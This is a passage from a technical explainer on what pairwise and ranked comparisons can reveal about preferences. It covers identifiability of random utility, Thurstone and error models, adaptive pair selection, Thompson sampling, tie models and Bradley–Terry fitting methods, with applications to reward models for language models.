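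Caradonna and Turansick prove that if two distributions over rankings predict the same choices from every menu, a finite sequence of these swaps turns one into the other. Sometimes a single swap isn't enough. For example, equal shares of abcdef, baefcd and cdbafe predict the same choices as equal shares of abefcd, bacdfe and cdbaef, but it takes two swaps to get from the first distribution to the second. We first swap the last four places between abcdef and baefcd, which produces abefcd and bacdef. We then swap the last two places between bacdef and cdbafe, which produces bacdfe and cdbaef.

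A swap has no effect unless at least two options are above the cut and at least two are below it. With only three options, choices from all menus therefore always determine the shares.

If raters never see some menus, more swaps are possible. Caradonna and Turansick cover this case by treating each rater as a list of answers, one for each menu, and letting two raters exchange their answers for a single menu. For example, if raters with the rankings ABC and CBA exchange their answers about A and B, their rankings become BAC and CAB. If they exchange their answers about B and C instead, their rankings become ACB and BCA. Applying each of these exchanges to 10 percent of raters with ABC and 10 percent with CBA turns the first mixture in the running example into the second.

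*Identification in the Random Utility Model* (Turansick, 2021) shows how to tell whether a distribution over rankings is the only one that fits choices from all menus. Each ranking is a route through Fiorini's graph. The flows show how much probability arrives and leaves by each arrow, but not which arrivals leave by which arrow. So if two routes meet and later separate, swapping the parts after they meet gives different rankings with the same flows. The distribution is unique exactly when no two of its rankings would change under such a swap.

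Turansick proves that learning which rankings people hold is no easier than learning how common each one is. In an example Peter Fishburn published in 1998, a population split equally between abcd and badc makes the same choices as one split equally between abdc and bacd, although the two populations have no ranking in common. Luce's model has the same problem. With four or more options, choices that follow the model determine the strengths, but more than one distribution over rankings always fits them.

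Researchers can remove the ambiguity by assuming that some rankings don't occur. If the city knew that any one of the four types of voters was absent, the polls would determine the shares of the other three. Caradonna and Turansick also propose a rule that uses a natural ordering of the options, such as cost, to pick a single distribution. In the transport example, it picks 5/8 suburban commuters and 3/8 urban commuters. However, the rule finds a distribution for any choices that fit the random order model, so researchers can't use such choices to show that it picked the wrong one.

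### Correlated scores

Thurstone's model can describe near-duplicates if their disturbances are correlated. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, ask what data would reveal these correlations. In this model,

p(a,b) = Φ((u(a) − u(b)) / s(a,b)),

where s(a,b) is the standard deviation of the difference between the two disturbances. Each pair therefore reveals the ratio of the score gap to s(a,b), but neither number separately. Once we fix the shift and the unit, three options have four free parameters and only three pairs.

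Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that with three or more options, any combination of scores and correlations gives the same pairwise probabilities as infinitely many others. For example, when all the scores are equal, every pair splits 50–50 whatever the correlations. If the scores all differ, we can change some of them slightly and adjust the variances and correlations to keep every ratio the same. The new correlations are mathematically possible if the change is small enough.

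In the running example, B's score could be halfway down from A's to C's, or two fifths of the way down. With suitable correlations, both versions fit the observed 60, 60 and 80 percent exactly. But if raters saw all three answers, they would choose A 51 percent of the time in the first version and 43 percent in the second.

Choices from sets of three supply the missing information because, together with choices from pairs, they determine the share of each of the six rankings. The rest of the proof is geometric. Since only differences between scores matter, we can plot the momentary scores of three options as a point in a plane. Three lines through the origin mark where two options tie, and they divide the plane into six wedges, one for each ranking. We can stretch the plane so that the noise spreads equally in all directions. We can then use each pairwise probability to calculate how far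 the center of the noise is from one of the lines. We can also use the wedge probabilities to find the angles between the lines, because a wider wedge contains more of the noise. The distances and angles determine the scores and correlations, apart from the shift and the unit. With more than three options, we can repeat this for different sets of three and use the pairs they share to put the results in the same unit.

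The method needs a lot of data. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues show that the number of observations must grow with the square of the number of options and with the inverse square of the permitted error. They also give a method that achieves this rate, but its guarantee requires observations in proportion to 1/γ²⁴, where γ is a lower bound on the probability of every ranking of any three options. Three options have six rankings, so γ is at most 1/6 and this factor is at least 6²⁴, or nearly 5 × 10¹⁸. The guarantee is therefore little help in estimating how many observations the method needs in practice.

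In simulations, each model used a person's ranking of four options to predict that person's choice between two others. When all average scores were equal and the scores were strongly correlated, a correlated model fitted to choices from three options was right 79 percent of the time. The same kind of model fitted to pairs did no better than chance, and neither did Luce's model.

The gains were much smaller on real data about sushi, jokes and films. Fitting the correlated model to choices from three options raised its median accuracy on one sushi data set from 65 to 68 percent, but Luce's model already reached 66 percent. On the other data sets, Luce's model and the correlated model fitted to sets of three were within a percentage point of each other. The correlated model fitted to pairs usually did worse than Luce's model, which has no correlations. On one set of Netflix ratings, it scored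 56 percent, compared with 61 percent for Luce's model.

Correlations can still matter for other decisions. For a menu of two kinds of sushi, Luce's model recommended fatty tuna and tuna. The correlated model fitted to sets of three replaced the fatty tuna with sea urchin, which divides opinion and appeals to people who like tuna less. With this change, more people found their favorite on the menu.

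### Errors and preference states

For models with errors, what the data can identify depends on whether we know which answers came from the same rater. Suppose each rater compares all three pairs of A, B and C once. There are eight possible answer patterns, and since their frequencies must add up to 1, seven of them are free. A model with six rankings and one error rate for each pair has eight parameters (five free ranking shares and three error rates), so the seven free frequencies can't determine them all.

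For example, suppose all six rankings are equally common and raters make errors 10 percent of the time on every pair. In a second case, raters never make errors on A against C but make errors 13.9 percent of the time on the other two pairs, and 14.8 percent of raters hold each of the rankings ABC and CBA while 17.6 percent hold each of the other four. Both cases produce exactly the same answer patterns, with 9 percent of raters answering in a cycle.

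Asking every question twice, as in Birnbaum's true-and-error model, gives 63 free frequencies. In the example, raters would then reverse their answers about A and C 18 percent of the time in the first case and never in the second. Under that model's assumptions, and with error rates below one half, the reversals determine each error rate. We can then correct the answer patterns for errors and calculate the share of each ranking. This last step works because the shares of the states in the BLIM can't trade off against one another once the error rates are known, as Stefanutti, Heller and colleagues (2012) prove in *Assessing the local identifiability of probabilistic knowledge structures*.

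### Why counting parameters is not enough

A model can have fewer parameters than free frequencies and still not be identifiable. Stefanutti and colleagues count 2q + k − 1 parameters and 2^q − 1 free frequencies for the BLIM with q problems, k knowledge states and two error rates per problem. The software page *Forward-/Backward-Gradedness and Downgradability of a Knowledge Structure* has an example with four problems and seven states (none, a, ab, ac, bc, abc and abcd). This gives 14 parameters and 15 free frequencies, so the data appear sufficient.

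But this structure is forward-graded in problem a, meaning that adding a to any state gives another state, so the data can't identify the rate of lucky guesses on a. Suppose students answer a correctly 20 percent of the time if they haven't mastered it and 90 percent of the time if they have. We could instead assume that lucky guesses on a never happen and that two ninths of the students in each state without a have mastered it. Since 2/9 of 90 percent is 20 percent, the answers to a would look the same, and the answers to other problems wouldn't change.

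A structure is backward-graded in a problem if removing that problem from any state gives another state. The same argument then applies to careless errors.

Preference states can have this property too. If raters may have cyclic preferences, reversing any one preference always gives another possible state, so a single round of questions can't identify any of the error rates. Allowing only rankings removes this problem, because reversing one preference sometimes creates a cycle, which is not a ranking. One round is still not enough, though, as the count above shows.

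### The Jacobian rank test

Stefanutti and colleagues offer a numerical test that works for any small structure. It uses the rank of the Jacobian matrix, which is the number of independent columns. The matrix has a row for each free answer pattern and a column for each parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the pattern's probability changes with the parameter. If some combination of small parameter changes leaves every probability the same, the rank is lower than the number of parameters.

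The test has three steps:

1. Pick parameter values at random.
2. Calculate the Jacobian matrix and its rank.
3. Compare the rank with the number of parameters. Any shortfall is the number of independent trade-offs.

A random point is enough because the rank reaches its maximum almost everywhere. Row reduction then shows which parameters trade off against each other, and researchers can fix some of them at known values. For example, they might set the rate of lucky guesses to zero for questions that require a written number. With 20 problems, the full matrix has more than a million rows, so the program adds one row at a time and keeps it only if it raises the rank.

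A full rank establishes only local identifiability, which means that no nearby parameter values fit equally well, though distant ones might. In the preference model, for example, we can reverse every ranking and replace each error rate e with 1 − e without changing the probability of any answer pattern. Requiring error rates below one half rules out this alternative.

Caradonna and Turansick give a condition for global identifiability. It applies to smooth models with as many selected choice probabilities as parameters and a suitable range of parameter values, such as all positive strengths. The Jacobian must have full rank everywhere, and the probabilities must approach the edge of their range whenever the parameters approach the edge of theirs. Luce's model meets both requirements.

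### Lasting disagreement and hidden ties

Often each comparison comes from a different anonymous rater, who must pick one of the two options. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) work out what can be learned about a single pair from such data in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*. A 50–50 split could mean that every rater answers at random, that half the raters always prefer one option and half always prefer the other, or that nobody has a preference and everyone has to guess.

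If raters without a preference toss a fair coin, A's 60 percent win rate over B could come from 20 percent of raters preferring A and the other 80 percent having no preference. Up to 40 percent could have no preference between A and C.

Asking the same raters again shows how much of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between them. Two different raters would disagree about A and C 32 percent of the time, because 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. If raters disagreed with their own earlier answers just as often, none of the disagreement would come from lasting differences, and if they never did, all of it would. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between the two disagreement rates is exactly half the variance between raters in their average answers, with A scored as +1 and C as −1. This assumes that a rater's two answers are independent given the rater's lasting preference. If raters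 remembered their first answer and repeated it, the lasting differences would look larger than they are.

Repeating a comparison doesn't show how many raters have no preference, since a rater who picks at random because the options seem equal looks the same as one who judges them carelessly. Researchers can measure this number directly by letting raters abstain, but that doesn't separate lasting disagreement from noise. To measure both lasting disagreement and the number of raters with no preference, researchers need to repeat comparisons and also let raters abstain.

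### A checklist

| What the model should reveal | Data it needs | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| One score per option, with a known link | Pairs that link all the options, with wins leading from every option to every other | A common shift, and the size of the noise |
| Scores for answers to many prompts | Comparisons across prompts as well as within them | One shift per prompt if raters compare only within prompts |
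| Shares of rankings of three options | All three pairs, plus choices from all three options | Nothing |
| Shares of rankings of four or more options | Each person's full ranking, or choices from all menus plus a suitable limit on the possible rankings | Without these, often which upper parts of rankings go with which lower parts |
| Correlations between normally distributed scores | Pairs, plus choices from sets of three | A common shift, and the unit |
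| Rankings and error rates | Answers from the same rater to every pair, twice, while preferences stay fixed | Nothing, if errors are independent and error rates are below one half |
| Lasting disagreement about one pair | Repeated questions to the same raters | How many raters have no preference |
| How many raters have no preference | An option to abstain | Whether the other disagreement lasts |

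## Collecting comparisons and fitting a model

With few options, the simplest plan is to ask about every pair. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) does this with a language model as the rater. It shows each pair in both orders and in several wordings, labels the two options with random letters, and asks each question several times. Showing both orders means that a tendency to pick the first option adds equally to both options' wins. A tendency to pick the letter A can still favor one option in a pair, since each option keeps its letter in every question about that pair. But each pair gets new random letters, so this tendency doesn't consistently favor any one option. The number of questions grows quickly, and ten options with three wordings and five repeats already require 45 × 2 × 3 × 5 = 1,350.

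Researchers who can't compare every pair may pick pairs at random. *Adaptive Simulation Experiment for LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) uses this method as a baseline, along with a round robin, which goes through the pairs in a fixed order. Both methods spread the comparisons evenly, but they continue to sample pairs whose answer is already obvious.

*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* points out that generating another answer from a language model is cheap compared with paying a person to judge it. Developers often generate two answers to each prompt and compare them. They could instead generate eight, which make 28 pairs, and pay raters to judge only the few most informative pairs.

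### Adaptive questions

Doignon and Falmagne describe how a knowledge assessment uses earlier answers to choose the next question. The program stores a probability for every possible state and repeats three steps:

1. Ask about the problem that the student has mastered with a probability closest to one half. If several are equally close, pick one of them at random.
2. Multiply the probability of every state that agrees with the answer by a number greater than 1.
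3. Divide all the probabilities by their total, so that they add up to 1 again.

To use this for preferences, we replace problems with pairs and knowledge states with rankings. If every pair has an error rate of 10 percent, the multiplier should be 0.9/0.1 = 9, which makes the second and third steps an application of Bayes' rule.

Suppose all six rankings of A, B and C are equally likely at first, and the rater answers "A over B". The three rankings that agree with this answer rise to 30 percent each, and the other three fall to 3.3 percent each. The probability is now 90 percent that A ranks above B, 63 percent that A ranks above C, and 37 percent that B ranks above C. The last two figures are equally close to one half, so the program picks either A–C or B–C at random. Suppose it picks A–C and the rater answers "A over C". The probability that B ranks above C is then exactly 50 percent,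 so the program asks about B and C next. The table shows what happens if the rater prefers B.

| Ranking | At the start | After "A over B" | After "A over C" | After "B over C" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 16.7% | 30.0% | 44.5% | 80.1% |
| ACB | 16.7% | 30.0% | 44.5% | 8.9% |
| BAC | 16.7% | 3.3% | 4.9% | 8.9% |
| CAB | 16.7% | 30.0% | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| BCA | 16.7% | 3.3% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| CBA | 16.7% | 3.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

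The same three answers in a different order would give the same final column.

With three options, the program still asks about every pair, but with more options it can save many questions. Ten options have 3,628,800 rankings and 45 pairs. If raters never made errors, 22 questions that each halved the possible rankings would be enough to find the right one. But the program must keep track of millions of probabilities. Doignon and Falmagne recommend the simple method for up to about 50 problems, where prerequisites among the problems rule out most states. For larger subjects, they divide the problems into groups and run linked assessments side by side.

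The rule also ignores differences in error rates. If raters answer a question almost at random, their answers provide almost no information, even if the program assigns each answer the same probability of being true.

### Thompson sampling

Someone who only wants to find the best option doesn't need the whole ranking. They can use Thompson sampling, which draws one possibility at random from the current beliefs and acts as if it were true. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) explains the usual version for outcomes that are either successes or failures, which represents beliefs about a success rate with a Beta distribution. This distribution is easy to update by adding each new success or failure to a count.

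If we start with every value of p(A,B) equally likely and A then wins three of five comparisons, a random draw from the updated beliefs favors B 34 percent of the time. If A wins 60 of 100, a draw favors B about 2 percent of the time. The method therefore explores widely at first and gradually settles on the options that seem best.

Double Thompson sampling adapts Thompson sampling to pairs. In *Duel-Evolve* (2026), the program draws two options independently, choosing each option with probability equal to its current probability of being the best, and has a judge compare them. It then uses the result to update its probability distribution over the options' Bradley–Terry scores. If both draws give the same option, *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) redraws the second until it differs from the first.

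After the answer "A over B" in the example above, A is the best option with probability 60 percent, C with 33 percent and B with 7 percent. Double Thompson sampling would next compare A with C 80 percent of the time, A with B 14 percent, and B with C 6 percent. Under the half-split rule, A–C and B–C tied because both would help equally to find the full ranking. *ActiveUltraFeedback* also describes InfoMax, a rule that chooses the pair with the most uncertain choice probability, regardless of how good the options are.

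Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, prove a guarantee for a method that collects comparisons while it trains a system. The total reward the system loses by not yet acting optimally grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so quadrupling the rounds halves the bound on the average loss per round. The proof assumes that the set of functions the system can learn includes the right one. Their analysis also supports comparing behavior from a newer version of the system with behavior from an older one, instead of drawing both from the same version.

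*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) provides some evidence that choosing pairs carefully helps in practice. In its experiment, simple reward models were trained on comparisons from Anthropic's HH data set, selected 50 at a time. Each reward model then picked the best of eight answers to new prompts. The paper's method beat a rule called selective sampling by the widest margin. It beat D-optimal design, a classical method that picks comparisons to make the parameter estimates jointly as precise as possible, by less. Two other reward models judged the selected answers, so the test doesn't directly show whether people would prefer them.

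### Ties

Researchers who let raters say "no preference" must decide how to count those answers. The simplest method gives each option half a win, as Cattelan did with the Viennese students' answers.

This keeps the scores simple but can't predict how often ties will occur. Roger Davidson proposed a model in 1970 that can. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, writes it as

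P(a wins) = v(a) / (v(a) + v(b) + 2ν√(v(a)v(b))),

where v is an option's strength and ν controls how common ties are. Two equally strong options tie with probability ν/(1 + ν), and ties become rarer as the strengths move apart. In the students' comparisons of London with Paris, ν is about 0.10 and London is 2.04 times as strong. Two equally attractive cities would tie about 9 percent of the time.

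An earlier model by P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper treats a tie as a difference too small to notice. Caron and Doucet (2010), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference for Generalized Bradley-Terry Models*, give the probability that a wins as v(a)/(v(a) + θv(b)), where θ is greater than 1. In terms of scores, a wins only when it seems better than b by more than ln θ. This is the tea drinker's threshold with logistic noise added. For London and Paris, θ is about 1.21. Both models can fit a single pair exactly, so comparisons of several pairs are needed to choose between them.

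### Response times and strength of preference

If many raters compare the same pair, the size of the majority suggests how strong the preference is. But reward models often learn from pairs that only one rater has seen. In that case, researchers could ask raters how strong their preference is, or measure how quickly they choose, since people tend to decide faster when one option seems much better.

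Response times are hard to compare between people because one rater may take longer over an easy question than another takes over a hard one. *ResponseRank* therefore compares times only within groups, such as the answers of a single rater. It ranks each group's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the scores so that faster comparisons tend to have larger gaps in score between winner and loser.

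The method treats the comparisons themselves as options in Luce's model. Suppose a rater makes one choice in 1.2 seconds and another in 2.3 seconds. Let g₁ and g₂ be the score gaps, winner minus loser, for the fast and slow choices. The method also adds an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero, called an anchor, at the bottom of the ranking. The likelihood is the probability of picking the fast choice first and then the slow one ahead of the anchor:

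e^g₁ / (e^g₁ + e^g₂ + 1) × e^g₂ / (e^g₂ + 1).

The anchor pushes both gaps to be positive, so training still uses which option won. If a group has only one comparison, the likelihood is e^g/(e^g + 1), the Bradley–Terry formula. Comparisons without a response time can therefore each go into their own group.

In simulations where faster answers signaled stronger preferences, the method matched the Bradley–Terry model with 61 to 83 percent as much data. It did worse with real response times from MultiPref, a set of comparisons by 227 crowdworkers. Those workers also had to rate the strength of their preferences and justify their answers, which may have hidden the link between response time and preference strength.

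Other signals worked better. MultiPref has four ratings of each comparison, and using their agreement to measure preference strength raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points. With this signal, the method matched the Bradley–Terry model with about 30 percent fewer pairs. However, collecting four ratings per pair is expensive, and needing fewer pairs doesn't necessarily mean needing fewer ratings. Asking raters whether their preference was slight or clear raised accuracy by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

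On MultiPref's own test questions, even a control using random strength rankings did better than the main Bradley–Terry baseline, so some of the improvement there came from the training method and not from information about strength. Random rankings gave no such benefit on RewardBench 2.

### Fitting the Bradley–Terry model

Let w(a,b) be the number of times a beat b. If the answers are independent, the likelihood of a set of scores is

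the product of p(a,b)^w(a,b) over all ordered pairs of options.

For the running data, this is p(A,B)⁶⁰ p(B,A)⁴⁰ p(B,C)⁶⁰ p(C,B)⁴⁰ p(A,C)⁸⁰ p(C,A)²⁰. To find the scores that maximize it, we take the logarithm and set its derivative with respect to each score to zero. The result is a simple condition: every option's expected number of wins must equal its actual number of wins. In symbols, for every option a,

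the sum of n(a,b) p(a,b) over all b = w(a),

where n(a,b) is the number of comparisons between a and b, and w(a) is a's total number of wins.

In the running data, A won 140 comparisons, B won 100 and C won 60. The fit depends only on these totals and on how often raters compared each pair. If A had beaten B and C 70 times each, and B had beaten C 70 times, the totals would be the same, and so would the fitted scores.

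Zermelo's method for solving these equations starts from any positive strengths and repeatedly applies

new v(a) = w(a) / (the sum of n(a,b) / (v(a) + v(b)) over all b).

If every strength starts at 1, the denominator for A is 100/2 + 100/2 = 100, so its new strength is 140/100 = 1.40. The table shows the results when we update all three strengths together.

| Round | Strengths of A, B, C | A over B | B over C | A over C |
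|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 1.40, 1.00, 0.60 | 58.3% | 62.5% | 70.0% |
| 2 | 1.53, 0.96, 0.53 | 61.4% | 64.3% | 74.1% |
| 3 | 1.58, 0.93, 0.52 | 62.8% | 64.2% | 75.2% |
| 6 | 1.61, 0.91, 0.51 | 63.9% | 64.0% | 75.9% |
| Limit | 1.62, 0.91, 0.51 | 64.0% | 64.0% | 76.0% |

The scores are the logarithms of the strengths. With B's score set to zero, they are about 0.58, 0 and −0.58. The fit overestimates the two 60 percent figures by four points and underestimates the 80 percent figure by four.

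Zermelo's method always reaches the best fit if a finite one exists, but it can be slow. Newman rearranges the same equations into a different update:

new v(a) = (the sum of w(a,b) v(b) / (v(a) + v(b))) / (the sum of w(b,a) / (v(a) + v(b))).

On the running data, this brings all three predictions within half a percentage point of the limit in two rounds, while Zermelo's method takes five. In Newman's simulations with 1,000 players and 50,000 games, it took an average of 12 rounds, compared with 1,270 for Zermelo's method. The gain was smaller on real data, where Zermelo's method needed between about 3 times as many rounds (for American football plays) and 41 times as many (for 247,531 comparisons of people's ages in photographs).

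Newman's method updates one strength at a time and uses each new value immediately. Han, Lu and Xu (2026) show in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* that if we update all the strengths together instead, this faster method may never converge, especially when the data are far from what the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Zermelo's method converges with either kind of update.

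### Regularization

A fit can also fail because an option has never lost, which makes its best-fitting score infinite. Regularization prevents this by adding a mild preference for moderate scores. Newman assumes that, before any data, an option's chance of beating an average opponent is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. This has the same effect as giving each option one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against an opponent with a strength of 1.

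Suppose D beats A in all five of their comparisons and there are no other data. With the imaginary comparisons, the best-fitting gap is about 2.2 instead of infinity, and the model predicts that D will beat A 90 percent of the time. With plenty of data, the imaginary comparisons have little effect. In the running example, they shrink the gap between neighboring answers from 0.576 to 0.571.

### Bayesian fitting

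A single best fit doesn't show how uncertain the scores are. A Bayesian fit starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each set of scores is before we see the data, and multiplies it by the likelihood to get the posterior distribution. We usually can't calculate the posterior exactly, but Markov chain Monte Carlo can draw samples from it. It builds a Markov chain whose stationary distribution is the posterior, so after enough steps the chain visits each region roughly in proportion to its posterior probability.

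Caron and Doucet do this with the alarm clocks that explain Luce's model. Each option's clock runs at a speed equal to its strength, and the option whose clock rings first wins. Nobody observes the waiting times, so the program makes them up in a way that fits the current strengths. It gives every strength a gamma prior with parameters α and β, where the gamma distribution is a flexible distribution over positive numbers, and then repeats two steps:

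1. For each pair, draw the total time until the first ring in all n(a,b) comparisons. This time has a gamma distribution with shape n(a,b) and rate v(a) + v(b).
2. For each option, draw a new strength from a gamma distribution with shape α + w(a) and rate β plus the total waiting time in all of that option's comparisons.

The second step estimates a clock's speed by dividing the number of times it rang first by the total time its comparisons took. In the best fit to the running data, with B's strength set to 1, A has a strength of 1.78. At these strengths, A's 200 comparisons would take 78.7 units of time in total on average, and dividing A's 140 wins by 78.7 gives 1.78 again.

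If we replace the random waiting times with their averages and choose the most probable strengths instead of drawing them, the two steps become Zermelo's method, apart from the effect of the prior. The Bayesian program usually discards the early samples, which still depend on the starting values, and keeps thousands of later ones.

With a weak prior, about 95 percent of the samples for the data in the running example would put the gap in strength between A and B between 0.24 and 0.92, which corresponds to a 56 to 71 percent chance that A beats B. This range reflects only the limited amount of data and assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is correct. A single sample of all the strengths is also enough for Thompson sampling, because the option with the highest strength in that sample is a random draw from the current beliefs about which option is best.

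*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) uses a different hidden variable, with a Pólya–Gamma distribution, for each comparison. Given these variables, the posterior for the relative scores is normal, so the program can draw all the scores together. This helps the Markov chain mix well even with few comparisons.

### Expectation–maximization for hidden preferences

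In the BLIM, the hidden quantity is the rater's preference state. If we knew every rater's state, we could find the share of raters in each state and the error rates by counting. If we knew the shares and error rates, we could work out how likely each state was for each rater. Expectation–maximization (EM) goes back and forth between these two calculations:

1. Guess the share π(K) of raters in each state K and the error rate for each pair.
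2. Expectation: for each rater, multiply π(K) by the probability that someone in state K would give that rater's answers. Divide by the total over all states to get the probability that the rater is in state K.
3. Maximization: replace π(K) with the average of these probabilities over all raters. Replace each error rate with the expected number of answers that contradict the rater's state, divided by the number of answers about that pair.
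4. Repeat the second and third steps until the values stop changing.

For knowledge tests, the third step estimates two rates for each problem. The careless-error rate is the expected number of wrong answers from students who have mastered the problem, divided by the expected number of such students. The lucky-guess rate is the expected number of correct answers from students who haven't mastered it, divided by the expected number of those students.

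To illustrate the method, suppose a person answers the same question twice in each of many sessions, and picks X both times in 41 percent of sessions, Y both times in 41 percent and one of each in 18 percent. We start by guessing that the person truly prefers X in half the sessions and has an error rate of 20 percent. If the two answers differ, exactly one is an error. If they match, both are errors with probability 0.04/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.059. The expected number of errors per session is 0.18 + 0.82 × 2 × 0.059 = 0.277. Dividing by the two answers per session gives a new error rate of 13.8 percent. Further rounds give 11.1, 10.2 and 10.1 percent, approaching the 10 percent that the formula for reversals gives directly.

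Each round of EM raises the likelihood or leaves it the same. But EM can get stuck at a local maximum that is not the best overall, so researchers usually try several starting points. When the parameters are not identifiable, EM still returns an answer, but that answer depends on the initial guess.

EM can also help describe individual raters. *New iterative algorithms for estimation of item functioning* (2023) applies it to test questions that people may guess at or answer inattentively, and averages the hidden quantities to estimate how inclined each person is to guess or slip. *Learning Sequences* (2008) proposed that ALEKS could use EM to estimate a student's rate of careless errors instead of assuming a fixed one, but did not specify the details. For preferences, a similar calculation could identify inattentive raters.

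### What the fit recovers when the model is wrong

The fitting methods above return scores even when the Bradley–Terry model doesn't describe the raters' choices. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) work out what the scores mean in that case.

They first give a condition under which the model is right. Suppose that, for a given prompt, the winning and losing answers in the data set come from two separate sources and neither depends on the other. Let p⁺(a) be the probability that the first source produces a as the winner, and p⁻(a) the probability that the second produces a as the loser. The odds that a is the winner when a and b appear together are then

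p⁺(a) p⁻(b) / (p⁺(b) p⁻(a)).

The odds that a beats b are the ratio of p⁺(a)/p⁻(a) to p⁺(b)/p⁻(b), so the data fit the Bradley–Terry model with these ratios as strengths. For example, if a developer draws winners A, B and C with probabilities 9/19, 6/19 and 4/19 and picks losers uniformly at random, A beats B in 60 percent of the pairs that contain both.

Conversely, any choice probabilities that fit the Bradley–Terry model could have come from two such sources, even if the actual data came about differently. Developers can use this condition to spot data for which the model may be wrong. For example, if they make the better answer in each pair by correcting the worse one, the winner depends strongly on the loser.

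When the model is wrong, the fit approaches the closest possible approximation as the data grow. Pukdee and colleagues show that "closest" means the smallest average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true choice probabilities and the fitted ones. For a pair with true probability p and fitted probability q, the divergence is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The divergence is zero when p = q and grows as they move apart. The average weights each pair by its share of the comparisons, so the model fits the most frequently compared pairs best and fits the others less well as a result. The table shows this for the running example, assuming true choice probabilities of exactly 60, 60 and 80 percent and 100 comparisons each of A with B and B with C.

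| Comparisons of A and C | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.9% | 60.9% | 70.8% |
| 100 | 64.0% | 64.0% | 76.0% |
| 1,000 | 66.2% | 66.2% | 79.4% |

How often raters compare each pair can change which option the fitted model ranks first. Suppose B is a draft answer, C is the same draft with a spelling mistake, and A is an unrelated answer. Raters choose A over B 55 percent of the time, A over C 60 percent and B over C 90 percent. If they compare each pair 100 times, B wins 135 comparisons and A wins 115, so the fit ranks B first, although raters choose A over each draft more often than not. If they compare A with B 1,000 times and the other pairs 100 times each, the fit ranks A first. The raters' preferences are the same in both cases. Thompson sampling and other adaptive methods make this effect harder to notice, because the program decides how often to compare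 each pair.

When choices don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't remove the resulting error. In one experiment, Pukdee and colleagues altered choice probabilities that fit the model so that they no longer did, but kept the closest Bradley–Terry approximation the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the fitted scores came close to those of that approximation for both the original and the altered data. The average error in the predicted choice probabilities fell to 2.8 percentage points for the original data but only to 6.6 points for the altered data.

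### Margin and connectivity

Even when the model is right, some data sets need many more comparisons than others. Pukdee and colleagues identify two reasons, one of which is the margin, the gap between the true scores of two options. If the error in the estimated gap is smaller than the margin, the fit still ranks the two options correctly, so larger margins make a ranking easier to learn.

Connectivity measures how well the compared pairs reveal differences that matter for the pairs we want to predict. It is low if two sets of scores can agree closely on the compared pairs and still disagree about the options in general. Suppose raters divide their comparisons equally among all three pairs of A, B and C. If they instead compare only A with B and B with C, equally often, connectivity falls by half. If 99 percent of their comparisons are between A and B and the rest are between B and C, connectivity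 falls to about 1.5 percent of its level under the equal three-way split, because C's score depends on very few answers. The bound on the average squared error in the score gaps is inversely proportional to connectivity.

In simulations with 16 items, spreading the true scores evenly improved accuracy most when data were scarce. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. Choosing pairs to increase connectivity helped only when the margins were large enough.

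Pukdee and colleagues also trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public data sets and tested them all on questions from UltraFeedback, one of the four. Here the margins come from the fitted scores because the true scores are unknown.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
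| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margin but did better than the two data sets with low connectivity, both of which focus on safety. PKU-SafeRLHF was slightly more accurate than HH-RLHF despite having much lower connectivity, so connectivity doesn't explain all of the results. With only four data sets, other differences between them could also explain part of the pattern.

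### Finding the ranking without knowing the noise

Someone who needs only the order of the options can assume less than the Bradley–Terry model does. In *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026) assume that each option has a fixed score plus independent noise from the same distribution. The distribution must be log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its density never curves upward. Normal, logistic and double exponential noise all qualify. The learner needs to know only an upper limit V on the variance of the noise, not which distribution it comes from.

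This is enough because a higher-scored option then wins more than half of its comparisons, and log-concavity sets a minimum for how much more. If the gap is ε and is not too large compared with the noise, the better option wins with probability at least

1/2 + ε / (2√(6V)).

With standard double exponential noise, V is about 1.64, so an option that is better by 0.5 must win at least 58 percent of the time. The Bradley–Terry model, which uses the exact noise distribution, gives 62 percent.

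Alovisetti and colleagues allow the estimated ranking to reverse two options only if their scores differ by less than ε. If raters rank all the options each time, the number of rankings needed in the worst case grows in proportion to V/ε², apart from logarithmic factors, so halving ε requires about four times as many rankings. If raters name only their favorite, the number of answers needed grows in proportion to V/(P ε²), where P is the probability that the least popular option wins. An option that wins once in 100 questions can therefore require about 100 times as many answers, because the data contain little information about it until it wins. With only two options, naming the favorite is the same as ranking them.

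The result holds even when the link function is wrong, but it does not cover every way a single score can fail. The assumption of independent noise excludes near-duplicates such as the two drafts. Choice probabilities of exactly 60, 60 and 80 percent are also excluded, because every link function for log-concave noise is steepest at a tie, as the three compared earlier are.

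## Testing whether the model's axioms hold

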